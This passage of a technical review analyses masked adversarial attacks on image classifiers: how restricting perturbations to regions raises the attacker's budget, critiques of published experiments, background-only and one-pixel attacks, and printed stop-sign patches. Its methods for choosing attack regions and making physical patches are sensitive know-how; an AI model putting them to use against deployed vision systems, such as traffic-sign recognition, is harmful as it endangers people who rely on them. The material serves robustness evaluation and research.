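Even if the update is masked correctly, the step that keeps values in their valid range can alter protected features. Captum clamps the whole input after each step, including the protected part. Its limits are infinite by default, so the clamp has no effect until the user sets them. Many image models expect pixels that have been rescaled to an average of about zero. If the user supplies such pixels with limits of 0 and 1, the clamp raises every negative value to zero, including those in the protected part.

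Saving the result as an 8-bit image can change it further. The format stores whole numbers from 0 to 255, so rounding removes any change smaller than half a step, or about 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. This usually removes tiny arithmetic errors from protected pixels, but it can also make an attack fail if it depended on very small changes to permitted pixels.

Saving the image as a JPEG can spread the perturbation outside the permitted region. JPEG compresses a picture in blocks of at least 8 × 8 pixels and discards some detail from each, so when a block straddles the region's edge, changing pixels on one side can alter pixels on the other. A lossless format such as PNG avoids this. Resizing also mixes neighbouring pixels, so a mask drawn at the model's input resolution may not correspond to any set of pixels in the original file.

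The evaluator should save the altered input, load it again and compare its protected values with those of the original file. The comparison should be exact, using the stored whole numbers, because a tolerance could hide a faint change spread over thousands of pixels. The evaluator should also run the model on the reloaded file and count the attack as a success only if the model still makes the error.

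## How much protection raises the attacker's cost

A short formula gives the extra perturbation budget an attacker needs against a linear model when a mask limits which parts of the input can change. The formula also predicts the extra budget well for deep networks when the mask is random.

### The linear estimate

Since a masked step lowers a linear score by at most ε times the dual norm of the masked gradient, an attacker who has to remove a given margin of score needs a budget of

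ε = margin / ‖M⊙g‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, prove this for linear two-class models, ignoring the valid range of the features. The mask changes only the denominator in the formula for the needed budget, so it multiplies that budget by the dual norm of the whole gradient divided by the dual norm of the permitted part.

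In ℓ2, the inverse of this factor is the alignment, α, which is the share of the gradient's length that lies in the permitted region. In a linear model, an attacker with a budget of ε confined to that region can change the output as much as one with a budget of αε on the whole input. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that the attacker keeps at least about half of this equivalent budget on a nonlinear model if the model's gradient is strong enough and changes slowly enough.

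Suppose the mask lets the attacker change a random fraction r of the features. The q-th power of the dual norm is the sum of |gᵢ|^q over those features, which is on average a fraction r of the sum over all features. The dual norm therefore shrinks to about r^(1/q) of its full value. The needed budget grows by a factor of about 1/r in ℓ∞, where q = 1, and about 1/√r in ℓ2, where q = 2.

When a perturbation is measured in ℓ1, the size the attacker needs depends only on the largest derivative among the values they can change. A random mask often protects the value with the largest derivative overall, but the largest remaining derivative may be nearly as large. Godfrey and colleagues estimate the difference by assuming that the derivatives follow a normal distribution. The last column below shows the results of their formula for a photograph with 150,528 values.

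| Permitted fraction | ℓ∞ budget grows by | ℓ2 budget grows by | ℓ1 budget grows by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.03 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 2 | 1.07 |
| 1/10 | 10 | 3.2 | 1.13 |
| 1/100 | 100 | 10 | 1.3 |

The effect of protecting features depends on the norm. An ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each feature separately, so the attacker cannot make up for protected features by changing the others beyond that limit. An ℓ2 or ℓ1 budget limits the combined size of the changes, so the attacker can change the permitted features more when the others are protected.

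Indirect evidence suggests that ℓ1 attackers have many good substitutes for the input values they would prefer to change. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the ℓ1 budget fixed but capped the change to each value, so an attack could not concentrate its whole budget on a few values. On an ordinary ImageNet network with a budget of 20, a cap of 4/255 forces any attack that uses the whole budget to change at least 1,275 values. The success rate of the ℓ1 version of APGD fell only from 89.0% to 85.0%. However, the attack has to apply the cap while it runs. Clipping a finished perturbation instead lowered the success rate by up to 88 percentage points, the same kind of loss that trimming causes with a mask.

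### The six-feature example with two features protected

The weights in the six-feature example are 4, −3, 2, −1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the attacker has to lower the score by 2.2. How much protecting two features helps depends heavily on which two are protected.

| Protected features | Sum of permitted absolute weights | ℓ∞ budget needed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 11 | 0.20 |
| 5 and 6 | 10 | 0.22 |
| a typical pair | about 7.3 | about 0.30 |
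| 1 and 2 | 4 | 0.55, but only 0.5 is available |

Protecting a random pair removes a third of the total weight on average, which leaves 7.33 and gives a budget of 0.30. This matches the 1/r rule, since two thirds of the features are permitted and 0.2 × 3/2 = 0.30. But the budgets for the 15 possible pairs range from 0.22 to 0.55, so the rule is a poor guide to the budget for any particular pair.

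### Masks that make the attack impossible

When features 1 and 2 are protected, the attack fails under any norm, because moving the other four features to their limits lowers the score by only 0.5 × 4 = 2.0, which is 0.2 less than the attack needs. An attack on any linear model is possible only if the unprotected features can together shift the score by at least the margin. Each feature can shift the score by at most its absolute weight times the distance it can move in the direction that helps the attacker.

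An attack can also be impossible because the permitted features have no influence on the score. Dohmatob and colleagues point out that if all the permitted directions are at right angles to the gradient, moving along them brings the input no closer to the boundary. This holds for linear scores and for convex ones, which only curve upwards. In a deep network, a zero gradient at the starting point does not rule out an attack. For example, the score 1 − 4u² has a slope of zero at u = 0 but falls to zero at u = 0.5. A gradient attack starting at u = 0 would stall, and an evaluator might wrongly conclude that the region is safe.

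Proving that a mask is safe takes a verifier, a program that can prove that no perturbation within a given budget changes a network's output. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) uses one to check, for each feature in turn, whether changing that feature together with all the features already released (left unprotected) could alter the prediction. If the verifier proves that this is impossible, the system releases the feature too. Otherwise it protects the feature and keeps the adversarial example that the verifier found. At the end, no perturbation of the released features within the budget can change the label, but releasing any one of the protected features as well would make an attack possible.

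The number of features the system must protect depends on the order in which it releases them. In the six-feature example with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, a set of features is safe to release if its absolute weights add up to less than 2.2 / 0.3 = 7.33. Starting with the smallest weights, the system would release features 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2, for a total of 7, and protect only feature 1. Starting with the largest, it would release features 1 and 2, also for a total of 7, and protect the other four. Both results are correct, and removing any feature from either protected set would make the release unsafe.

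The researchers designed the system to explain predictions and treat the protected set as the explanation. On a handwritten "2", this set includes the white stroke and some black background pixels, since whitening those background pixels could turn the digit into a "0" or a "3". *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (2022) also defines a perturbation budget that keeps chosen features fixed, and computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on each class score. If the correct class's lower bound is above every other class's upper bound, fixing those features rules out any attack within that budget. If the bounds overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the bounds may be loose.

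### The square-root rule in deep networks

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, had already proved the ℓ2 rule for random subspaces. Their attacker can move only along m randomly chosen directions in a space of d features, and looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. For a linear classifier, the distance to the boundary along those directions is about √(d/m) times the shortest distance, with high probability. This is the 1/√r rule with r = m/d. With 1% of the dimensions, the distance is only ten times the shortest. Along a single random direction it is √d times the shortest, or nearly 400 times for a photograph, which helps explain why networks tolerate random noise far better than adversarial perturbations.

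The theorem extends to nonlinear classifiers if the boundary between two classes is flat enough. Fawzi and colleagues fit the largest possible balls against the boundary on either side and define its curvature as one divided by the smallest ball's radius. The boundary must be flatter as m falls, because the perturbation has to be larger and is more likely to reach a place where the boundary bends. When m is 1% of the input's dimensions, the smallest ball's radius must be at least about 500 times the distance from the input to the boundary. The needed perturbation is then between roughly 0.9 and 1.5 times the square-root prediction.

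Measured perturbations were closer to the prediction than that. Fawzi and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 images each, using a new random subspace for every image. At 1% of the dimensions, the average perturbation was 1.05 times the prediction on MNIST, 1.10 times on CIFAR-10 and 1.04 times on both ImageNet networks. The ratio varied much more across individual MNIST digits, with a standard deviation of 0.34, as 1% of the dimensions there is only about eight directions.

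Unlike a mask, these random directions each mix all the pixels, so every pixel can still change, though not independently. A mask that permits changes to 1% of the pixels keeps 1% of the squared gradient on average, but the share varies more from mask to mask if a few pixels hold most of the gradient. Godfrey and colleagues compared the two kinds of restriction on MNIST with an ℓ2 budget and got similar results.

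### Measured success with random masks

Godfrey and colleagues also measured how often attacks succeed at a fixed budget. They used 16 steps of PGD to attack a small convolutional network on MNIST, a ResNet9 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 on ImageNet. For each image, they drew a new random set of values that the attack could change, counting each colour channel of a pixel as a separate value. They tested 32 budgets and 32 set sizes on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and eight of each on 10,000 ImageNet photographs.

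Attacks succeeded less often at the same budget when fewer values were permitted, but the curves had the same shape. Multiplying each ℓ∞ budget by the permitted fraction r made the curves for all the fractions nearly coincide, and multiplying by √r did the same for ℓ2. An evaluator can therefore estimate the effect of a random mask without running a masked attack. If a tenth of the values are permitted, an attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 should succeed about as often as an attack on the whole image with a budget of 0.8/255.

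With some standard step-size settings, PGD never reached the edge of the budget, so the attack was effectively using a smaller one. The researchers chose larger steps, and in ℓ∞ they increased them slightly as the permitted set shrank. In ℓ1 the curves did not match as closely, and the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet fell at the largest budgets. A larger budget can't make the best possible attack weaker, so the researchers suspected that their optimiser was at fault.

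Every wrong answer counts as a successful attack, even on images that the network already got wrong. The ResNet50 was 72.84% accurate, so an attack that did nothing would score about 27%. This makes the success rates look higher than those in studies that use only correctly classified images, but it doesn't affect how the curves line up.

Godfrey and colleagues report that attack success fell significantly only when the attacker could change less than about 10% of the input. This is consistent with the required ℓ∞ perturbation doubling when half the values are protected, because the success rate measures only whether the perturbation budget is large enough, and against an ordinary network the budget is often far larger than needed.

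In a hypothetical set of images, the ℓ∞ budget needed when the attacker can change the whole image is spread evenly from 0.2/255 to 1/255. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 succeeds on every image as long as they can change at least an eighth of it; at an eighth, the hardest images need the full budget. The success rate falls to 75% at a tenth, 25% at a twentieth, and practically zero at a fortieth. With a budget of only 2/255, the success rate starts to fall once the attacker can change less than half of the image, and it is 37.5% at a quarter. The 10% figure is therefore specific to the networks and budgets tested.

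The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 results are also consistent with each other. Fawzi and colleagues found a square root because they measured Euclidean length. In the invented example, an ℓ2 attacker with eight times the budget needed for the hardest image could lose access to all but 1/64 of the features before any attack failed. Dohmatob and colleagues cite an attack that changed as few as 1,665 randomly chosen values of the roughly 150,000 in an ImageNet photograph and succeeded more than 98.6% of the time.

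### An experiment with central masks

Real protected regions rarely consist of randomly scattered pixels. In *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) confined three attacks to a central region of the image. They used 50 ImageNet photographs from nine classes, an InceptionV3 network, and masks that they describe as leaving 100%, 75%, 50% and 25% of the pixels open to the attack. The table gives success rates, and iteration counts as multiples of the count without a mask.

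| Mask as described | FGSM success | PGD success | Carlini-Wagner success | PGD iterations | Carlini-Wagner iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 76% | 100% | 82% | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 72% | 100% | 88% | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 60% | 84% | 82% | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| 25% | 22% | 36% | 72% | 23.6 | 6.9 |

Reddy and Gujral conclude that PGD and Carlini-Wagner tolerate a mask better than FGSM, and that Carlini-Wagner best balances success and visual quality. Their experimental design supports only part of this.

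FGSM counted as successful if the network's confidence in its original prediction fell by at least 50%, while the other two attacks had to change the label within 250 iterations. A network whose confidence drops from 0.9 to 0.45 may still give the correct answer, so FGSM's 22% and PGD's 36% measure different things. FGSM also had a larger perturbation budget, 0.05 against 0.02. Under the smallest mask, FGSM's success rate was 29% of its unmasked rate and PGD's was 36% of its own, which doesn't clearly show an advantage for iteration.

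Carlini-Wagner had no hard limit on the size of its changes, so it could compensate for a smaller region by making larger ones. Reddy and Gujral also set κ, the confidence margin at which the attack stops increasing the logit difference, to 1,000. The attack focuses solely on shrinking the perturbation once the difference reaches κ, which is very unlikely at that setting. Under the smallest mask, the range between the attack's largest and smallest change was 114% wider than without a mask. Its 72% success rate shows that an attack can often succeed in the central region when larger changes are allowed, but it doesn't show that Carlini-Wagner would outperform PGD under the same limit.

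The sample is only 50 images, so each one counts for two percentage points. PGD's 36% is 18 images, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24% to 50%. Carlini-Wagner's rise from 82% to 88% under the first mask is three images. The mask can't have helped the attack, since it only removes options. Shirian and colleagues saw similar rises when they tightened their caps, and attribute them to the optimiser's limited computation.

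### Why PGD fell to 36%

If the attacker can change a quarter of the pixels, the results for random masks suggest a smaller loss than Reddy and Gujral measured, most likely because their smallest mask let the attacker change far fewer pixels.

The percentages Reddy and Gujral give for their masks seem to describe the side of the permitted square relative to the image's side, rather than its area. FGSM changes every permitted pixel by ε, so its average change over the whole image should be proportional to the permitted area. A mask that permits a quarter of the pixels should therefore lower this average by 75%, but they report a fall of 93.71%. This matches a central square of 75 × 75 pixels, which covers 6.29% of their 299 × 299 images. The fall of 43.37% reported for the "75%" mask likewise matches a square of 225 × 225 pixels. The three masks therefore seem to have permitted about 57%,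 25% and 6.3% of the pixels.

On this reading, PGD succeeded 84% of the time when it could change a quarter of the image, but only 36% of the time when it could change about a sixteenth, where the linear estimate is that the attacker needs 16 times the ℓ∞ budget. This broadly matches what Godfrey and colleagues found below 10%.

Reddy and Gujral count the 70% fall in PGD's average change under the smallest mask as a gain in imperceptibility, but that average includes the protected pixels, which don't change. If the permitted area shrank by 94%, the unprotected pixels changed nearly five times as much on average as before.

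PGD's settings may explain some of the failures. Its step size was 0.01 and its budget 0.02, so a pixel that starts unchanged can change only by 0, ±0.01 or ±0.02. An attack that can barely succeed within the budget may need finer adjustments. The location of the region also matters, because a central square covers a different part of the gradient than randomly scattered pixels covering the same area.

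Reddy and Gujral report that the gap between PGD's largest and smallest pixel changes grew by 288.64% under the smallest mask, which doesn't fit their stated settings. After one step, some pixels have normally increased by 0.01 and others decreased by 0.01, a gap of 0.02. The budget allows a gap of at most 0.04, so the increase can't exceed 100%. Either the settings used differ from those printed or the attack did not enforce its budget, so PGD's success rates are only rough evidence for any scaling rule.

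Each run was limited to 250 iterations. With the smallest mask, PGD averaged 23.6 times as many iterations as it did without a mask, so unmasked PGD averaged at most about ten. Nearly two thirds of the runs with the smallest mask used all 250 iterations without success. If the average excludes those runs, it understates how much the mask slowed the attack.

### Models trained to resist attacks

Fawzi and colleagues, Godfrey and colleagues, and Reddy and Gujral all tested networks with ordinary training. An adversarially trained network leaves the attacker less spare budget, so protection should reduce success sooner. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues already withstood PGD at 8/255 on nearly half the images. If the linear estimate holds for that network, protecting a random half of the values would make the same budget equivalent to only 4/255. Some attacks that had barely succeeded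 would then fail, with the permitted fraction still far above 10%.

This is a prediction, and the closest measurements are about training. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) varied the budget by region during training, with 6/255 in one region and 12/255 in the others. Changing which region got the smaller budget raised accuracy on unaltered images from 76.77% to 78% and accuracy under attack from 46.75% to 47.69%. Where the training budget is placed therefore has some effect on the network's robustness, but the experiment doesn't measure how much a mask would hinder an attacker.

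Shirian and colleagues restricted the attacks themselves, using caps rather than masks. In each of 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinary network, some cap of 32/255 or less preserved at least 95% of the uncapped success rate. Adversarially trained networks varied more, and no single cap suited them all. A scaling rule fitted to ordinary networks may therefore need to be checked on each adversarially trained network.

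## Which part of an image is left open: object, background, frame or patch

The scaling rules for random masks depend only on how many pixels the attacker can change. In most realistic cases, the attacker can change only one part of the image, such as the background or a sticker, and the location and shape of that part also matter.

### Squares, frames and scattered pixels

Ozbulak and colleagues compared three kinds of region on ImageNet photographs of 224 × 224 pixels: a square in the centre, a frame around the edge, and randomly scattered pixels. Each kind came in three sizes, covering about 17%, 28% and 45% of the image. (They describe the frames as 20, 34 and 58 pixels wide, which matches those percentages only if the width counts both sides, so the narrowest frame is 10 pixels deep.)

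Their attack runs for 250 sign steps towards a target class. Each step changes every permitted value by 0.004, or about one level on the 8-bit scale. They made each adversarial example on one of three networks (AlexNet, VGG-16 or ResNet-50) and tested it on another, which gives six pairs. For each pair, they collected 2,000 adversarial examples that transferred when the attack could change the whole image. They then attacked the same photographs under each of the nine masks.

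Most of the masked versions transferred too. Depending on the pair, the rate was 52% to 73% with 17% of the pixels open, 63% to 76% with 28% open, and 75% to 83% with 45% open. The paper's abstract gives an average of 76%, but these 18 rates average about 69%. The researchers picked photographs on which the unmasked attack transferred, so its rate is 100% by construction, and the comparison leaves out any photograph on which only a masked version would have worked. The rates also pool the three shapes, so they don't show whether a square transfers better than a frame.

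### Do regional attacks need less distortion?

Ozbulak and colleagues also claim that, depending on the region, a localised attack needs significantly smaller perturbations than an attack on the whole image. The table averages their results over the six pairs. Without a mask, the average perturbation size was 5.80 in ℓ2 and 0.05 in ℓ∞.

| Region | ℓ2 size with 17%, 28% and 45% open | ℓ∞ size with 17%, 28% and 45% open |
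|---|---|---|
| Centre square | 4.27, 4.94, 5.86 | 0.10, 0.09, 0.09 |
| Scattered pixels | 5.59, 5.74, 6.41 | 0.12, 0.10, 0.09 |
| Frame | 6.63, 6.55, 6.95 | 0.15, 0.12, 0.11 |

The average ℓ∞ size of the perturbation went up under every mask, and the average ℓ2 size fell clearly only for the two smaller squares. Masks look better when the comparison is made photograph by photograph. Among masked examples that transferred, about 78% had a smaller ℓ2 size than the unmasked version of the same photograph, and 43% had a smaller ℓ∞ size. A minority of photographs with very large perturbations pulls the averages up.

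A mask can't reduce the size of the smallest perturbation that works, because it only restricts which pixels the attack can change. If a masked attack finds a smaller perturbation than the unmasked attack does, the unmasked attack must have missed the smallest one. That is unsurprising, because the attack neither limits nor minimises any norm.

A sign step is especially wasteful in ℓ2 because its length grows with the number of values it changes, whether or not they matter. One step over all 150,528 values of the photograph has an ℓ2 length of about 1.55, compared with 0.62 for a step over the smallest square. An attack confined to that square can therefore take more than twice as many steps before its perturbation reaches the same length.

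The six-feature example shows the same pattern. A sign step on all six features has an ℓ2 size of 0.49. If only the first two features are open, the attacker must change each by 2.2 / 7, or 0.314, for an ℓ2 size of 0.44. Masking shortens the sign attack's perturbation, even though the shortest possible perturbation grows from 0.398 to 0.44. The ℓ∞ size rises, as it did in the experiment, from 0.2 to 0.314.

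Ozbulak and colleagues suggest that localised attacks could undermine defences claimed to be robust within a given budget, "certified or not". A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the label, and that proof already covers every masked perturbation of the same size. The concern is reasonable only for defences that researchers have tested with a few attacks, where a masked attack might find a perturbation that the others missed.

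The experiment does support a comparison between regions, because the attack and the area are the same in each column. At every size, the centre square needed the smallest ℓ2 perturbation on average and the frame the largest, with scattered pixels in between. The paper also reports that opening more pixels reduces the ℓ2 size for frames and scattered pixels, which is roughly true of examples made on AlexNet, but the size mostly increased for the other two networks.

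### Attacks that leave the object alone

A central square usually contains at least part of the object, whereas Rothberg and colleagues left the object untouched. They used a small network to propose a box around the object in each of nine photographs, then ran PGD on Inception v3, changing only pixels outside the box. The correct class dropped out of the ten most likely classes in all nine photographs, and its average probability fell from 0.71 to 0.0002. Inception v3 had already misclassified one photograph, of a kite, as an umbrella, so the attack caused eight new errors. The attack changed 49% of the pixels on average, but only 15.5% in a photograph of a hammer.

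Nine photographs are too few to estimate a rate. Rothberg and colleagues ran larger tests on smaller images, where they kept the middle pixels fixed instead of locating the object and let every other pixel change by up to 0.3. Accuracy fell from 99.19% to 0.08% on MNIST and from 95.17% to 59.26% on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 accuracy is surprisingly high given that 0.3 is a very large change for a colour picture, perhaps partly because the perturbation was trimmed after the attack finished.

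Li and Chen (2020), in *Towards Visual Distortion in Black-Box Attacks*, ran a larger test on photographs, using the object boxes that come with ImageNet. Their attacker sees the network's scores but not its gradients. For each pixel, the attack keeps probabilities for raising the value by 0.05, lowering it by 0.05, or leaving it unchanged. At every iteration it redraws the changes for a random 1% of the pixels, queries the network, and makes the new draws more likely if they helped. The loss penalizes visible distortion. The researchers allowed up to 40,000 queries per image and used only images with at least 10% of their area outside the box.

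| Network | Success, whole image | Success, outside the box | Average queries, whole image | Average queries, outside the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 100% | 90.1% | 845 | 4,275 |
| ResNet-50 | 100% | 93.8% | 401 | 3,775 |
| VGG-16 | 100% | 94.7% | 251 | 3,104 |

The success rates are weak evidence about backgrounds because a budget of 0.05 is almost 13 of the 255 pixel steps, far more than an ordinary network usually withstands. The results for random masks suggest that an attacker with this budget would succeed on most regions larger than a tenth of the image. The query counts are better evidence, since attacks took 5 to 12 times as many queries when the object was protected. But a smaller region would probably take more queries wherever it was, and there was no comparison with random regions of the same size.

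Li and Chen's measurements only partly support their claim that attacking only the background reduced visual distortion on all three networks. On VGG-16, the structural measure that the attack tries to minimise rose slightly, from 0.072 to 0.074, and on ResNet-50 the colour difference rose from 0.741 to 0.805.

### One pixel on the object or beside it

An attack that changes a single pixel tests location more finely, because the attacker can't make up for a poor region by changing more pixels there. *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) split each image into foreground and background and searched each part for one pixel that would change the label. The pixel could take any colour.

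The researchers searched by differential evolution, a method that needs no gradients. It starts with 400 candidates, each with a position and a colour. It makes a new candidate by adding the difference between two existing candidates to a third, and keeps the result if the network's confidence in the correct class falls further. To enforce the mask, they undid any change outside the permitted part before evaluating the image, so a candidate positioned there could not lower the network's confidence.

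| Network and dataset | Anywhere | Foreground only | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 43.4% | 41.6% | 18.2% |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 21.0% | 19.2% | 9.8% |
| AllConv, CIFAR-10 | 12.8% | 11.8% | 6.2% |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 11.2% | 10.7% | 6.9% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 3.8% | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 3.6% | 3.1% | 1.0% |

Restricting the attack to the foreground barely reduced its successes, while restricting it to the background eliminated between a third and three quarters of them. The foreground attack was more successful on all six networks. The ImageNet percentages are less reliable because they are based on few cases. With 420 photographs per network, the background figure for ResNet-50 represents four photographs.

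The first row also suggests that most images vulnerable in the background are vulnerable in the foreground too. If the unrestricted search found every vulnerable image, 43.4% of images were vulnerable somewhere. The foreground and background figures add up to 59.8%, so at least 16.4% were vulnerable in both parts, which is nine tenths of those with a vulnerable background. Changing a single background pixel seems to work mainly when the image is already close to the decision boundary.

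Differences in area could distort the comparison, because Wang and colleagues don't control for them and a larger region offers more pixels to try. The search also missed some attacks, which could distort it further. On VGG-16, the success rate in the background fell from 51.4% with three pixels to 48.2% with five, even though an attacker with five pixels can leave two of them almost unchanged. Counting an image as vulnerable if any of nine targeted searches succeeded raised the five-pixel rates to 66.8% for the background and 90.6% for the foreground. With this more thorough search, the foreground rate is still higher, but by a smaller proportion.

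These results are consistent with each other if a background pixel has less influence than an object pixel on average but still has some. An attacker who can change only one pixel is much less effective when that pixel must be in the background. When every background pixel can change a little, the number of pixels makes up for the weaker influence of each one.

### Why the background can decide a label

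Units in the first layer of a convolutional network respond to windows only a few pixels wide. Each later layer combines neighbouring outputs from the layer before, so units deep in the network respond to large parts of the image. According to Li and Chen, this gathering of context is why changes to the background alone can fool a classifier.

Changing only the background can change the label partly because many networks, including ResNet-50, end by averaging their features over a coarse grid of positions, usually 7 × 7 for a 224 × 224 photograph. Suppose an object fills 16 of the 49 cells, and each of those cells gives the correct class a 10-point lead over its nearest rival, while the 33 background cells give neither class a lead. The average lead is 160 / 49, or about 3.3 points. If the attacker shifts each background cell by 5 points towards the rival, the average becomes (160 − 165)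 / 49, or about −0.1, and the label changes even though the object cells have not.

In this invented example, the network doesn't use the background when classifying an unaltered photograph, and the attack still succeeds. So a successful background attack doesn't show that a network normally relies on backgrounds. Rothberg and colleagues infer such reliance from their results when they describe classifiers as unnecessarily dependent on the background. They may be right, but a better test would be to place the same object in front of different ordinary backgrounds and check whether the label changes.

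### Choosing the mask

Protecting the object requires deciding which pixels belong to it. A box is easy to draw, but it usually includes some background, so the protected region is larger than intended. It can also cut off part of the object, and Rothberg and colleagues concede that their attack changed a few pixels that weren't background.

Segmentation follows the object's outline more closely. For ImageNet, Wang and colleagues used U²-Net, a neural network that picks out the most eye-catching object, and checked the results by hand. They report that such networks do very poorly on the tiny CIFAR-10 images, so they used GrabCut for those. GrabCut models the colours of the foreground and background, then looks for a boundary that avoids cutting between similar neighbouring pixels. It needs some help from a person.

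An attacker wants to find a small region where changes do the most damage. Finding the best region exactly would require running a full attack on every possible one. That takes far too much computation, so most methods pick the region first and then optimise the pixels inside it.

Zhang, Wang and Ruan (2020), in *Fooling Object Detectors*, used a saliency map to choose which pixels to change. They attacked two object detectors, which draw a box around each object they find and label it. Competition rules let the attacker change at most 2% of the pixels, by any amount, in no more than ten connected regions. The method scores each pixel by averaging the input gradient over several noisy copies of the image, and keeps the pixels that score well above the mean. The result is usually a scatter of dots, so a second step keeps or adds each pixel that has at least half of its neighbours in the mask,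 and removes the rest. If the mask still breaks the rules, the method raises the threshold and tries again. PGD then computes the perturbation inside the mask.

The regions often fell on meaningful parts, such as a horse's eye. Yet the entry finished 17th, and Zhang and colleagues found that in other leading entries, thin lines did more damage than compact blobs while changing fewer pixels. Shape seemed to matter more than location. They suspect that a line crosses the receptive fields of many more units than a blob does, but they haven't tested this.

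Wu and colleagues choose where to put a rectangular perturbation by sliding a plain grey rectangle over the image and recording the loss at each position. They then run PGD only at the position with the highest loss. A rectangle of 100 × 50 pixels has 21,875 possible positions in a 224 × 224 image, so even this search takes many forward passes. A faster version uses the input gradient to shortlist 30 positions and tries the grey rectangle only on those.

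The attacker wants to know how far a patch with the best contents could lower the score at each position, whereas covering a position with grey measures how much the network depends on what was there. In the six-feature example, every feature starts at 0.5, so a mid-grey patch over any two neighbours changes nothing and all positions tie. With the best contents, a patch on the first two features lowers the score by 3.5, and one on the last two lowers it by only 0.5. The gradient immediately distinguishes these positions, but on a deep network it predicts the effect of changes as large as a patch makes less reliably.

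A third approach is to find the mask by optimisation. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, first look for a perturbation anywhere on a traffic sign that moves the network towards a target class, with an ℓ1 penalty that pushes most changes towards zero. The places where the change exceeds a threshold become the mask. They then discard this perturbation and optimise a new one inside the mask, applying random shifts, rotations and brightness changes at each step so that it doesn't depend on one exact view. Tao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception*, train a network to predict the location and use PGD to compute the perturbation. They perturb data shared between vehicles rather than pixels.

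### Patches, glasses and borders

To first order, a patch that covers a fraction r of an image has about the same effect as changing every pixel in the image by r/2 of the pixel range, so the area of a patch can be compared with an ℓ∞ budget on the whole image. This assumes that the gradient is spread evenly over the image and that raising and lowering a pixel are equally likely to help the attack. An attacker who can set a pixel to any value can move it all the way to black or white, so the average move within the patch is half the range.

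| Share of the image covered | Equivalent ℓ∞ budget on the whole image |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2.6/255 |
| 6.5% | 8.3/255 |
| 10% | 12.8/255 |
| 20% | 25.5/255 |

By this estimate, LaVAN's visible noise, which covers 2% of the image, is a modest attack, and glasses that cover 6.5% of the image are roughly equivalent to the common whole-image budget of 8/255. These comparisons are rough because the changes are so large.

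The best-known attacks of this kind differ mainly in what determines the perturbed region. Wu and colleagues simulated eyeglass frames, which sit in a set position on the face, and stickers that the attacker optimises for one stop sign. They also simulated the adversarial patch, a more ambitious attack in which a single sticker is meant to make the network output a chosen class whatever object the sticker is on.

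That changes the optimisation. The attacker no longer has one image x and one mask M, and instead seeks patch contents p that maximise

the average, over many images and positions, of log P(t | (1 − M)⊙x + M⊙p),

where P(t | …) is the probability that the network gives to the target class t. A patch that has to work everywhere can't exploit the details of one picture. We should therefore expect it to need more area than a patch made for a single image, though once made it can be reused.

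Adversarial framing, as Ozbulak and colleagues describe it, enlarges the image and puts the perturbation in the added border, leaving every original pixel unchanged. A border 4 pixels wide around a 224-by-224-pixel image makes up about 7% of the enlarged image. The frames that Ozbulak and colleagues tested instead overwrite the image's outermost pixels. These frames were the least efficient of the three regions they compared, but that result is little evidence of how well an added border works when its pixels can take any value.

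### From the file to a printed sign

Patches attract attention because someone could print one. Pavlitska and colleagues printed altered stop signs, pinned them to a white wall and moved a camera towards them to imitate an approaching car. One version of the attack limited the changes to grey marks faint enough to pass for dirt or graffiti, and the other allowed conspicuous changes. They tested three networks commonly used for traffic signs, each trained separately on American and German signs. The table shows how often the networks classified a sign as the attacker's target class.

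| Network | American, inconspicuous | American, visible | German, inconspicuous | German, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | 100% | 100% | 1.7% | 39.1% |
| Large network | 52.0% | 61.0% | 2.7% | 4.6% |
| Network with a spatial transformer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A spatial transformer is a stage that learns to crop and straighten the sign. The rates run from 0% to 100%, so any single figure for "printed attacks on traffic signs" would be meaningless. Each cell comes from one printed sign, so a different print might have given a different rate.

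The visible attack made the third network on American signs classify the digital image as a speed limit with 99.99% confidence, but it never worked on the printed sign. The random shifts and brightness changes used during optimisation evidently didn't cover all the ways that printing and filming alter an image.

The researchers also attacked five general-purpose networks digitally and found them much less vulnerable than the usual traffic-sign networks. The small network, which is the standard test model for attacks on American signs, was the easiest to fool. Wu and colleagues used the same design for their stop-sign experiments. Published success rates on this network probably overstate how vulnerable other networks are.

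### Training against small changes and training against rectangles

Training a network to withstand changes of up to ε in every pixel also covers masked attacks with the same ε, because their perturbations are among those the network trained on. Consistent with this, when Rothberg and colleagues attacked the area outside the middle of CIFAR-10 pictures, the loss rose to 2.96 for an ordinary network but only to 0.52 for one trained on whole-image attacks.

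Training a network only on changes outside the middle of the picture did little to protect it from changes to the whole picture. Its loss was 0.23 under an attack outside the middle but 45.4 under an attack on the whole picture, compared with 54.0 for the ordinary network under the whole-picture attack.

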